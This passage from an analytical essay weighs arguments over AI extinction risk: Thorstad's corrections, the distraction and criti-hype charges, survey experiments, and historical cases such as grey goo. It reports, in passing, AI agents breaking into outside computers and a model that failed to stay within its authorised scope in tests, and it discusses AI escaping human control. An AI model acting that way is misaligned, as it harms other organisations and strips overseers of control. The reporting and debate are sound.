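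Defenders of action on AI usually answer more simply that 5% is not a tiny probability. That is true of the chance of catastrophe, but the chance that one person's contribution prevents it may still be minute. If a $1 billion programme lowers the risk by a tenth of a percentage point, a $100 donation accounts for a reduction in probability of about one in ten billion. Voting is similar, since one vote almost never decides an election, yet hardly anyone calls it a case of Pascal's mugging. Many small contributions together can have a substantial chance of making a difference.

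Another complaint is that every innovation carries some tiny risk of a catastrophe that nobody has imagined. If extinction counts as an infinite loss, any such risk outweighs every possible benefit, and people should never have invented anything. This is a good reason not to treat the loss as infinite. If the loss is finite, the risk can be weighed against the unimagined dangers of refusing the innovation. A society that rejected a new vaccine technology, for example, might have no defence against a later plague. Bostrom counts permanent stagnation as an existential catastrophe, so by his standard, stopping technology forever would not prevent one.

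When both options carry dangers nobody has imagined, those dangers give little reason to prefer either one. A specific account of how the harm would happen, with some evidence for its steps, can give such a reason. The complaint therefore works against the argument that nobody can rule the harm out, but not against arguments like Carlsmith's, which give such an account.

### Thorstad's recalculation

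In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) accepts for the sake of argument that future lives count as much as present ones, but he thinks the usual calculations still exaggerate the benefit of lowering the risk.

His first criticism is that Bostrom treats a danger that recurs every century as if people could remove it once and for all. A billion years is ten million centuries. To have even a one-in-100-million chance of surviving that long, humanity would need to keep the risk below about two in a million per century. Many of the writers who stress existential risk put it at 15–20% for this century alone. Bostrom's apparently minute improvement therefore requires cutting the risk per century by a factor of about 100,000, and later generations would have to keep it that low.

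Thorstad also argues that these calculations leave out background risk, the danger from other causes. If the total risk of extinction stays at 20% in every century, humanity lasts five centuries on average, counting the present one, so preventing extinction now saves only about five centuries of human life. With Bostrom's population of a billion, lowering this century's risk by one millionth of one percentage point is then worth about 50 lives instead of 100 million. People who expect the world to remain more dangerous should therefore value a given reduction less.

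Thorstad reworks a published estimate of the cost-effectiveness of a $250 billion programme to reduce biological risks by 1%. The most favourable version of that estimate put the cost of saving a year of life at between 12.5 cents and $5. Thorstad assumes a background risk of 20% and a programme that affects only the present century, which raises the cost to between $250 and $1,000. He estimates that good global health programmes save a year of life for about $100.

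Thorstad's third criticism is that these calculations assume the future will hold as many people as it could support. Demographers expect the world population to peak and then decline. One projection he cites, by Mike Geruso and Dean Spears, estimates that at most 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born if current trends continue.

The main reply is that we live in what Ord and others call the time of perils, when the risk is high but will soon fall to a very low level and stay there. If it fell to one in a million per century, the survivors could expect to last a million centuries. Even someone who gives this a 1% chance should expect 10,000 centuries on average, not five. The arithmetic works, but the reply relies on a small chance of an enormous future, which is what troubled critics about the mugger. Some might add that a safe superintelligence would end the perilous period, but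 that assumes superintelligence will be developed, which many sceptics doubt.

Thorstad's corrections also leave a great deal at stake. If background risk stays at 20% per century and the population at a billion, lowering this century's risk by one percentage point would still save 50 million lives on average.

### When the argument needs a tiny probability

Thorstad quotes an estimate by the charity evaluator GiveWell that $5,000 spent on mosquito nets saves a life. If nets stayed that cheap, $1 billion would save 200,000 people. The table shows how far a $1 billion safety programme would have to lower the probability of extinction to do as much good.

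| Lives at stake | Number | Reduction needed |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone alive today | 8 billion | 1 in 40,000 |
| A billion people at a time, with a steady 20% risk per century | 5 billion | 1 in 25,000 |
| Bostrom's billion years on Earth | 10^16 | 1 in 50 billion |
| Bostrom's future of simulated lives | 10^52 | 1 in 5 × 10^46 |

In the last two rows, the required reduction is so small that nobody could show whether the programme had achieved it. Those versions of the argument depend on tiny probabilities, and Pascal's mugging is a serious objection to them.

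In the first row, by contrast, evidence about the risk can change the answer, as it did with the boiler. If the risk is 5%, the programme has to remove at least 1/2,000 of it to be worth the money. If the risk is 0.4%, it has to remove at least 1/160. If the risk is only one in a million, the programme isn't worth the money even if it removes the danger completely. The row assumes that everyone dies, but people could be disempowered without dying.

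Nobody knows whether $1 billion would buy such a reduction, and some measures might increase the danger. Independent testing would sacrifice far less than a long halt to AI development, which would mean going without whatever medicines and other benefits the technology would have brought. People who raised a false alarm would also lose some credibility. Thorstad argues that the present level of policy concern needs a correspondingly strong argument. That is reasonable for a long halt, but testing and incident reports can be justified by a much weaker argument. Carlsmith's estimate, or even a figure a tenth as large, is enough to make them worth trying.

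Someone who cites a 5% risk to escape the charge of Pascal's mugging can't then rely on 10^16 future lives to justify measures that would not be worth their cost for people alive today. That argument relies again on the assumptions about distant populations and background risk that Thorstad questions, so it needs a separate defence.

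## The case that the alarm diverts attention and serves the industry

Even a correct warning can do harm if it draws attention away from other problems. Some critics say that talk of extinction distracts people from harms that AI already causes. Others say that it benefits the companies whose staff do much of the talking. The two claims need separate evidence, because extinction warnings could crowd out news of biased software without making anyone money, or attract investors without reducing public concern about bias.

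### The distraction argument

In *AI and the falling sky*, Jecker, Atuire and colleagues (2024) retell a Buddhist tale about a hare that is hit on the head by a falling fruit, concludes that the earth is ending, and soon has deer, tigers and elephants stampeding with it. Jecker and her colleagues think existential risk from AI has a similar hold on the public because it makes good headlines. Meanwhile, people pay less attention to algorithms that discriminate, AI-generated child abuse images and the exploitation of workers in poorer countries. In the University of Washington's *Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from risks AI poses today*, Jecker suggests that the industry might overlook such harms because few people who work in it need to fear that a sexist or racist algorithm will keep them from getting a job, a loan or parole.

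The ethicists also object to technology executives leading the public debate on AI ethics, because people who profit from AI have a conflict of interest. In *Beyond the robot apocalypse* (2024), a companion post, they call the growing power of large AI companies a better starting point for criticism. They want a "wide-angle lens" that takes in extinction from AI as well as present harms, AI's benefits, and other existential risks such as nuclear war.

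Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, point out that governments pass only so many laws a year, that funders have limited budgets, and that people take cues from one another about what to worry about. A problem that becomes a "global priority" must therefore displace others. They also give an example in which trying to reduce existential risk could worsen other problems. Limits on the open release of AI models might keep a dangerous system out of circulation, but might also make AI less transparent and protect monopolies.

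That example is more persuasive than the general point about scarcity, which doesn't show what extinction research displaces. Money spent on extinction research might otherwise have funded work on biased algorithms, or it might have funded a faster chatbot. Some research also serves both aims. Richards and colleagues themselves want more research on detecting manipulative behaviour in AI systems, which would help against both current scams and a future superintelligence.

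The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres think the problem includes the ideology behind the alarm as well as the attention it diverts. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from Gebru's research institute, DAIR, presents their paper on why companies are trying to build AGI. TESCREAL is their acronym for seven overlapping movements: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. They trace these movements' values to twentieth-century eugenics. In their view, the same ideology produces both the promise of a machine-made utopia and the fear of extinction, while the language of "safety" helps companies avoid answering for systems that harm marginalised people. They would prefer engineers to build systems for well-defined tasks, which people can test properly.

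Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, asks whether the label is informative. It covers people with opposite aims, since some members of these movements want AGI as soon as possible and others, such as Eliezer Yudkowsky, want nobody to build it. The movements' intellectual history may help explain why wealthy donors find the subject so absorbing, but it can't settle how dangerous AI is, because people whose ideas have an ugly history can still be right about the danger.

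The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna reject the danger itself. According to Jacobin's *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (2026), their 2025 book *The AI Con* describes AI as elaborate autocomplete and tries to expose talk of existential risk as a scam. Bender had earlier helped to popularise the phrase "stochastic parrot" for a program that strings words together by their statistical patterns without understanding them. In the podcast episode *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole (with Dr. Nathalie Maréchal)* (2026), Bender and Hanna criticised a panel on the existential threat of AI that Senator Bernie Sanders had hosted. The episode's description calls the panel part of his "descent into doomerism".

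If Bender and Hanna are right about what AI can do, any time a senator spends on the risk of extinction is wasted. But their argument depends on that technical claim, and the charge of distraction adds little to it. Jecker's version of the charge is harder to dismiss, because a real but modest risk can still get too much attention.

### Hoes and Gilardi's experiments

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, the political scientists Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether reading about extinction makes people care less about present harms. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants, and registered their hypotheses in advance. The first experiment had 3,000 participants in the United States, the second had 3,000 split evenly between the United States and Britain, and the third had 4,800 in the United States. They recruited all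 participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and balanced the samples for gender and political ideology.

Hoes and Gilardi assigned participants to four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with short opening texts about either existential risks, immediate harms or benefits of AI, and the control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the style constant. In the first study, participants then rated how likely AI was to cause various outcomes or be capable of causing them. Hoes and Gilardi realised that this question mixed two things, so they added separate questions about how likely each outcome was within ten years and how large its impact would be.

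The table shows how the existential headlines changed the ratings. The adjusted p-value accounts for the number of hypotheses tested, and by convention a value below 0.05 is statistically significant.

| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
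| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

If extinction stories distracted people, the seven changes for immediate harm should be negative. Six are positive, though only one of those is statistically significant. The seventh, a fall of 0.42 points in Study 2, narrowly misses significance, and Hoes and Gilardi did not find it again in Study 3, which had a larger sample. But the unadjusted p-value of 0.45 in Study 3 implies a plausible range from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4, so a small distracting effect on perceived impact remains possible. Hoes and Gilardi's statement that they found no consistent evidence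 of distraction is fair, and more careful than their title.

Participants also rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and rated the immediate harms as more likely. Even those who had just read five stories about catastrophe did so. The fear that a few alarming headlines will make the public forget about deepfakes and job losses therefore looks exaggerated.

However, the experiments don't reproduce the scarcity that Richards and colleagues describe. The control group read nothing, so comparing it with the existential group shows the effect of adding headlines about extinction to what people already knew. On a real front page, a story about extinction may take the space of a story about a biased welfare algorithm, and a reader who never sees the second story can't worry about it. Reading five headlines in one sitting may also affect people differently from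 years of coverage. Nor did the experiments test how people divide limited legislative time, grant money or reporters among different risks.

### Legislators, funders and newsrooms

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, also treats institutional attention as an open question. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential AI governance agendas can leave a "visibility gap" around documented harms. The evidence from particular institutions is mixed.

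According to *Big bang, low bar*, discussion of human extinction reached the White House, Downing Street and the European Parliament before Britain held its AI Safety Summit in November 2023. But a House of Lords committee called apocalyptic concerns exaggerated and told policymakers not to let them distract from immediate problems such as cyber attacks and disinformation, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. The committee did not rule out catastrophe, and noted the lack of early-warning indicators.

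Better evidence of distraction comes from the institute that Britain set up around the time of the summit. In February 2025 ministers renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Here a public body chose severe risks over discrimination, but its new remit also included fraud and child sexual abuse, which are not speculative.

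The European Union's AI Act of 2024 shows that one law can address both present harms and the risks of the most powerful models. It bans practices such as social scoring, sets rules for AI in hiring and lending, and puts separate duties on the makers of the most powerful models. In July 2026 the EU postponed the rules for high-risk uses, including hiring and lending, until December 2027 or later, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The EU presented the delay as a way to simplify the rules for business. The delay was a setback for people who want protection from biased algorithms, but extinction warnings had little to do with it.

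The clearest evidence that the alarm diverts funders' attention comes from the philosopher William MacAskill, a leading longtermist. Jecker and colleagues report that he accepts that his view favours moving resources away from present concerns, such as global poverty, towards preventing existential catastrophe. They also quote the philosopher Amia Srinivasan, who asked why anyone would buy mosquito nets "when there's a robot apocalypse to halt". But people in the same movement still buy the nets, and GiveWell, which Jecker and colleagues list among effective altruism's charities, still recommends them. MacAskill's concession is also about money for the poor, so it doesn't establish that work on biased algorithms would have received the money instead.

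News coverage depends partly on whom reporters treat as experts. In Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, the science writer Philip Ball complains that journalists covering the warnings of September 2026 hardly questioned where the warnings came from. Bender similarly said that reporters listen in awe to people from the industry, whether hopeful or fearful, and put critical voices in the "sceptics box" or ignore them.

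But the same wave of coverage also gave critics an occasion to write about harm that AI is already doing, as Branko Marcetic did on 24 September in Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026). Researchers could test whether the coverage diverts more attention from such harm than it draws to it by counting stories about discrimination, surveillance and working conditions before and after a surge in extinction stories. If those stories fell as extinction stories rose, and no other big news explained the fall, that would be much better evidence of distraction than impressions of the headlines.

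### Criti-hype

In 2021 Lee Vinsel, who studies science and technology at Virginia Tech, coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that "both feeds and feeds on hype". The critic accepts a company's inflated claims about its product but presents them as dangers rather than benefits. For example, if a social media company tells advertisers that it can steer people's behaviour, a critic who warns that it controls people's minds is repeating its sales pitch.

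Richard Seymour applied the idea to AI in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Seymour admits that threatening to kill the customers seems a strange way to sell anything, but he argues that a technology powerful enough to destroy humanity also looks worth a huge share of society's resources. He adds that the warnings can also justify building it ("The risk is the justification"), because careful people who expect careless ones to build a dangerous machine can tell themselves that they have to build it first.

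Seymour's full argument, which Internazionale's *Il panico fa crescere i guadagni* (2026) summarises in Italian, includes an example from mathematics. OpenAI claimed that thousands of its agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. He objects that the company had built on two mathematicians' results, that nobody had peer-reviewed the work, and that the Clay Mathematics Institute still listed the problem as unsolved. He thinks stories about agents escaping control exaggerate AI's powers in the same way. Employers can then use the prospect of automation to hold down wages, even where machines can't yet do the work.

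In the article, Seymour accepts that Coxon and his former colleague Evan Hubinger speak in good faith, although earlier in September he had called AI risk "100 percent bullshit" on X and described it as a public relations game. This makes his argument stronger, because a sincere warning can help a company as much as a cynical one. It also means he can't use the benefit to the company as evidence that the warning is false.

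The Canadian technology critic Paris Marx argues more modestly that people shouldn't treat the industry as the most trustworthy source on where its technology is heading. The New Republic's *The AI Giants’ Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch* discusses Jack Clark's forecasts of self-building AI alongside the historic sums the companies are raising.

Hoes and Gilardi's results offer some support for the first step in the criti-hype argument, that alarm can make a technology look more powerful. People who read about existential risk rated AI as more capable of causing catastrophe, and in the first study also as more capable of causing immediate harm. The experiments didn't test the next step, that looking powerful attracts customers or investors. Most industries act as if looking dangerous doesn't attract customers. Airlines, for example, don't draw attention to crashes. AI companies may be different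 because their investors are paying for what the technology might do later, but the argument still needs evidence that fear makes those investors pay more.

Leigh Phillips answered Seymour in Jacobin the next day. He granted that the charge of criti-hype seems reasonable after the costly excitement over cryptocurrency and the metaverse. But he pointed out that the wolf in "The Boy Who Cried Wolf" turns out to be real, and argued that false alarms are a reason to examine the evidence more carefully. *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, another reply from the left, published in The Nation, cites a summer of AI agents breaking into other organisations' computers as evidence. Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* adds the political argument that people who treat AI as a mere word-guessing program leave others to decide how society will use it.

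### Marcus's own goal

Gary Marcus thinks society should work harder on AI safety, but he objects to the tactics of people who wanted to slow AI down. In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* (2026), he argued that they had sped it up by announcing that language models would soon transform the world. In his view, this gave AI companies free publicity and persuaded governments that national survival depended on the technology.

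Marcus's main example is a dispute between Anthropic and the American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, resisted the use of its AI for mass surveillance and for drones that operate without a human in the loop. Hegseth rejected his terms, and OpenAI signed a contract that Marcus considers weak and full of loopholes. Marcus asks why Hegseth was so aggressive and answers, "Perhaps in part because of the hype". He is right to hedge, because a defence department has obvious uses for software that can analyse intelligence or find security flaws, and would probably want it even if nobody had ever mentioned extinction.

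The history of the companies gives the own-goal argument better support. Seymour notes that fear of AI was part of the justification for founding OpenAI in 2015 as a rival to Google's DeepMind. Former OpenAI staff with similar worries then founded Anthropic. In 2023 Sam Altman wrote that Yudkowsky had perhaps done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI, by interesting many people in it, helping DeepMind get early funding and influencing the decision to start OpenAI. Altman was needling an opponent, so he may have exaggerated Yudkowsky's influence. Even so, two of the leading AI companies exist partly because their founders were afraid of who else might build AGI first.

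That doesn't show how much slower the race would have been without them. Google had the researchers, the chips and the money, and its staff invented the Transformer. Rivals might have appeared anyway once language models began to sell. Marcus also assumes that the warnings oversold the technology, and he worries that people will no longer listen when true AGI arrives. If the warnings were accurate, governments would have noticed the technology's power eventually, and the warnings at most made them notice sooner.

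### What the companies gave up and gained in 2026

A company that warns only to impress investors is unlikely to accept large losses by acting on its warnings. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning (training through trial, error and reward) on its latest models for two weeks. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, as it explained in *Path to Astra*. Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. In September OpenAI again paused the training of its most capable models, then shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Reuters relayed that news in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*.

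These decisions count against the idea that the warnings are pure marketing, because delays put a company at a disadvantage when a rival may release a better model within weeks. They are weaker evidence of concern for humanity. OpenAI acted after its agents had attacked outside computers, and a company unconcerned about extinction would also want to prevent a repeat, if only to avoid lawsuits. A pause in training also doesn't interrupt sales of existing products. The shelved release is better evidence because it meant giving up a product that customers would have paid for. A cynic can reply that a model too dangerous to release makes excellent publicity, but if releasing and withholding a model both count as advertising, the company's choice can't be used to test whether the cynic is right.

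Meanwhile, the companies grew very fast. In August, Reuters reported in *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* that Anthropic had passed that annual rate by the end of July. *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B*, published by Axios, cited unnamed sources for a figure more than three times what OpenAI had reported for 2025. In September, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI was seeking money at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, up from $852 billion in March. Alarm evidently hasn't ruined these businesses, but useful products would also explain their growth. Customers who pay for programming help are buying working code, whatever they think about extinction.

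The companies' record doesn't neatly fit Marc Andreessen's charge that they want regulation to shield them from competitors. Altman signed the 2023 statement that said reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. But a year later OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have imposed safety duties on developers of the most expensive models, which few small competitors could have afforded to build. Anthropic asked for changes, got some of them, and then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but the governor vetoed it.

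By September 2026 OpenAI was calling for mandatory national rules. Later that month it joined Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI in signing a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. This record suggests that companies are more comfortable with general warnings than with a specific law that would bind them. Critics have good reason to object when the same companies help write the rules, whether or not the danger is real.

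Many of the people who give the warnings have no such stake. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak more freely, and Yoshua Bengio has spent his career mainly at a university. Coxon gave up his job. None of them is free of other motives, since people who give warnings can enjoy the fame and nonprofits have to please their donors. But a wish to sell AI doesn't explain why people who don't sell it, some of whom want governments to ban it, give the same warnings.

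### Scepticism as a political tool

Seth Baum, who studies global catastrophic risks, raised the opposite suspicion in *Superintelligence Skepticism as a Political Tool* (2018). He thought AI companies might one day have a profit motive to play down superintelligence. Tobacco, oil and chemical companies with the same motive had paid for doubt about the harm their products did. They didn't have to prove the products safe, because an undecided public rarely demands regulation. One tobacco company wrote in a 1969 memo, "Doubt is our product." Baum expected the tactic to work well for AI companies, since the subject is so uncertain and there are plenty of honest sceptics to quote. He also wrote that most scepticism so far appeared to be sincere.

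Part of Baum's prediction has come true. In August 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported on Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million to oppose candidates who favoured strict AI regulation. Its backers included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI. Brockman was therefore helping to fund opposition to laws that his own chief executive's warnings of extinction might prompt.

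The distraction argument also comes from people and institutions with ties to the technology industry. Agüera y Arcas, who helped to write one of its best statements, is a vice president at Google. The university press release in which Jecker criticises the industry's conflicts of interest also praises a research partnership with funding from Amazon and Nvidia. These ties do not make Jecker or Agüera y Arcas wrong. If self-interest were enough to refute a claim, readers would have to reject both the extinction warnings and much of the case against them.

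A speaker's motive affects how much a statement should change a listener's mind. Suppose a listener gives AI a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, and then a company warns of one. If the company had a 90% chance of giving that warning if the danger is real and a 60% chance if it isn't, she should raise her estimate to about 7%. If the company would have been equally likely to give it either way, because fear is good for business, her estimate should stay at 5%. It should fall only if she thinks the company is more likely to warn when there is no danger. The profit motive gives her a reason to ignore the warning, but her 5% estimate came from other evidence, and she still has to decide what to do about that risk.

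## How a possibility comes to be presented as pressing

A warning can become more alarming on its way to the public even if nobody profits from it or means to mislead. A philosopher drops a condition, a colleague quotes one number from a wide range, a speaker adds a vivid story, and an editor cuts the remaining caveats to fit a headline. Each change may be small, but together they can turn "this might happen if several other things happen first" into "this is coming".

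### From "if" to "when"

In *If and Then*, a 2007 critique of the ethics of nanotechnology, the German philosopher Alfred Nordmann described how people forget the "if" in a claim about a future technology. In one of his examples, it is reasonable to say that if medicine could ever stop people ageing, society would have to ask whether withholding the treatment amounted to killing. But that question is so gripping that people start to debate it as though the treatment were on its way. Someone who doubts that the research will succeed may then be accused of condemning people to death. Nordmann called this a "radical foreshortening of the conditional". *AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026), a review of academic papers on existential risk from AI, quotes the phrase.

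People can forget the conditions attached to claims about AI. "If AI systems take over all AI research, governments may have only months to react" is a reasonable claim, but a listener may remember only that governments have months to react. If the condition has a 30% chance of coming true and the consequence then has a 50% chance of following, the chance of both is 15%, but a listener who forgets the condition may put the chance of the consequence at 50%.

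Ignoring the condition is a mistake about probability, but it can be reasonable to prepare before the condition is met. A hospital can rehearse for a train crash without anyone expecting one. Nordmann worried that ethical attention is scarce and that discussing remote futures uses it up. The philosopher Rebecca Roache replied in 2008 that refusing to discuss speculative scenarios would also have disadvantages. Both have a point, and how much attention a scenario deserves depends partly on its probability, so ethicists still need to take the condition into account.

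Citing a single number can also hide a wide range of opinion. Bareis and colleagues found several papers that cite a survey by Katja Grace and colleagues for a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2061. That date combines very different answers. Researchers from Asia put the 50% point 30 years after the 2016 survey, while researchers from North America put it 74 years after. When Grace and her colleagues asked when machines would be able to do every occupation, instead of every task, the date moved almost 80 years later, although the two questions describe nearly the same thing.

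Vivid detail can make a scenario seem more probable, as the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated in a 1983 paper. They asked 115 professional forecasters about the following year. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations. The other estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two powers would suspend relations. The second scenario can't be more probable than the first, because it includes the first. But the forecasters gave it an average of 0.47%, against 0.14% for the suspension alone. The invasion supplied a reason for the suspension, which made the suspension easier to imagine.

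In the best-known experiment from the same paper, Tversky and Kahneman described Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about social justice. Of 142 students, 85% thought she was more likely to be a bank teller and active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. Some critics think the students took "bank teller" to mean one who wasn't a feminist, which would make the answer less foolish. Wording does affect how often people make this mistake. In a question about heart attacks, 65% of participants made it when asked for percentages, but only 25% did when asked how many people out of a hundred fitted each description.

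The forecasters' error is easy to repeat with AI. "A swarm of agents seizes the internet in 2029, shuts down the power grid and causes a global catastrophe" may feel more likely than "AI causes a global catastrophe by 2036", although it is less likely. A listener can still learn from a scenario if it describes a route to disaster that she hadn't considered. She should then raise her estimate of the overall probability of disaster, and keep it above her estimate for that scenario.

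Finally, an editor has about a dozen words for a headline, and "if", "perhaps" and "by his own estimate" are easy to cut. Readers can still find these qualifiers in the article, but in experiments published in 2014, the psychologist Ullrich Ecker and colleagues found that slightly misleading headlines could distort what people remembered or concluded from an article even after they had read it.

### What 81 papers assumed

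Bareis and colleagues studied the assumptions scholars rely on when they describe AI escaping human control. On 27 September 2024 they searched the academic databases Scopus and Web of Science for terms such as "existential risk", "human extinction" and "rogue AI". They found 233 publications, of which 45 were duplicates. They used the abstracts of the other 188 to select 110 that were in English and dealt mainly with existential risk and AI's part in it. They dropped 29 of these after a closer reading. At least two of the three researchers read each of the remaining 81, using a shared list of things to look for.

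Many of the papers compare AI with people, using the Turing test, games such as chess and Go, or lists of tasks on which a machine would have to outperform people. A "considerable proportion" also bring in consciousness, sentience or self-awareness. One author expects AI to develop motives once it becomes aware of its own mortality. Bareis and colleagues noticed that writers often switch from "AI" to "AGI" or "the singularity" at this point, without explaining how one would turn into the other. This is a fair criticism of those papers, but it doesn't affect an argument such as Carlsmith's, which concerns what systems can do and doesn't require machine consciousness.

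The reviewers found calculations of time and probability almost everywhere. One author gives AGI a 5% chance of arriving within the next few years, and another argues that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100 at the latest. Others describe a sudden leap to superintelligence, which would leave people little time to act. Bareis and colleagues think such figures make their authors seem objective and also imply what readers should do. If someone writes that a measure would cut the risk by a certain percentage, for example, readers take it that they ought to adopt the measure.

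Almost none of the papers discuss the chips, data centres, investment and politics on which AI depends. Thorstad is one of the exceptions. Bareis and colleagues conclude that authors can describe a runaway machine so easily because they leave out whatever might slow it down. They turn their findings into a checklist for readers, which includes these questions:

- Do the authors judge AI's progress by games and benchmarks?
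- Do they treat human and machine abilities as equivalent, or move from AI to AGI without saying how?
- What would they accept as proof that AGI has arrived and that people have lost control?
- Do they expect growth to be linear, exponential or dependent on circumstances?
- Do they present the risk as something they can calculate, and in what tone?
- Do they discuss economics, infrastructure, ownership and regulation?
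- Do they or their employers have an interest in drawing attention to AI?

The question about proof is the most useful, since an author who can't answer it has probably not made a testable claim. Readers can also use the list to test reassurances, for example by asking what evidence would persuade a sceptic that people were losing control, or whether an investor who calls the danger absurd owns shares in AI companies.

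The review has the weaknesses of a qualitative reading by critics. Bareis and colleagues write "many" and "considerable proportion" without giving counts, so readers can't tell whether an assumption appears in 20 of the papers or in 60. They don't report how often two readers of the same paper agreed. They also set out to find exaggeration and dramatic language, and concluded by calling these futures "wishful worries", a phrase for problems it would be nice to have. Sympathetic readers might have judged the same papers differently, and they can check because Bareis and colleagues published the full list.

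The choice of databases also matters, because the reviewers excluded reports, books and blogs, where much of the debate takes place. They admit that critics of the risk also seem to publish elsewhere. They also searched two years before the twenty-two researchers described earlier discussed hardware limits in their paper on automated AI research. In their introduction, Bareis and colleagues list Marc Andreessen among the people whose political ties helped bring existential risk to the centre of American policy, although he is one of the best-known opponents of the idea.

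The review mainly assesses how well 81 papers support their claims, not how dangerous AI is. For example, a paper that ignores chip supply is weak even if chips turn out to be plentiful.

### Grey goo

The fear of "grey goo" is a good historical test because scientists examined it officially and its originator changed his mind. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the American engineer K. Eric Drexler imagined molecule-sized machines that could build things atom by atom, including copies of themselves. If each machine took 1,000 seconds to make a copy, one would become more than 68 billion in ten hours. Drexler wrote that they would outweigh the Earth in less than two days, except that the bottle of chemicals feeding them would run dry long before then.

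People remembered the "grey goo" from Drexler's *Engines of Creation* but forgot that the replicators he first described depended on a bottle of chemicals. Drexler was partly responsible, since in a later chapter he warned that tougher replicators might feed on the living world and reduce it to dust within days. In April 2000 Bill Joy, then chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, repeated this warning in *Wired* magazine and added that such an end could come from "a simple laboratory accident". That could happen only if somebody built a molecular machine that copied itself, the machine survived outside the laboratory on whatever it found there, and it spread faster than people could stop it. Nobody had come close to meeting even the first condition.

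In 2003 British newspapers reported that Prince Charles was afraid of "grey goo", tiny robots that devour the planet. He wrote the next year that he had never used the expression and that such stories belonged in science fiction.

The British government had meanwhile asked the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering to assess nanotechnology. In their report of July 2004, the two academies said they had found no evidence in the peer-reviewed literature that such machines were possible, and no interest in developing them among mainstream scientists or industry. They judged the prospect too distant to regulate. They were more concerned about loose nanoparticles, which had rarely made headlines. Manufacturers were already producing these particles, but scientists hardly understood their effects on health, and the academies wanted regulators to treat them as new chemicals.

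That summer, Drexler revised his view in *Safe exponential manufacturing*, a paper he wrote with Chris Phoenix. They argued that a factory made of molecular machines would not need any part that could survive and multiply on its own. A machine that could do so would be difficult to design and useless to a manufacturer, so nobody was likely to build one by accident, though they still thought that someone might one day build one deliberately. Drexler told the journal *Nature* that he wished he had never used the term "grey goo".

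The argument that worked against grey goo is not enough to dismiss the fear of AI. The Royal Society reached its verdict on grey goo by asking whether anyone had evidence that the machine could exist and whether anyone was trying to make it. Companies are spending enormous sums trying to make superintelligence, and they already use AI systems for part of their AI research. Whether there is evidence that superintelligence could exist is still in dispute.

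### The 2015 open letter

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of powerful technologies, published an open letter titled *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*. The signatories asked for more research on making AI systems do what people want. They wrote that an end to disease and poverty was "not unfathomable", and that researchers should find out how to gain AI's benefits while avoiding "potential pitfalls".

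CNET reported in its headline that experts had signed a letter "to protect mankind from machines". BBC News said they had pledged "to rein in AI research", although the signatories had asked for more research. Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015) points out that neither story quoted anyone who had helped write the letter. Instead, reporters used older remarks by Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking, neither of whom was an AI researcher.

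Bart Selman, a Cornell computer scientist who contributed to the letter, told Popular Science that it was meant to calm the fears that journalists were spreading and to raise more immediate problems. One such problem was that a mortgage company's software might dig too deep into an applicant's data and break the law. He described a takeover by superintelligent machines as "not that big of a worry for us". Viktoriya Krakovna, one of the institute's founders, was alarmed that the coverage had focused almost entirely on superintelligence.

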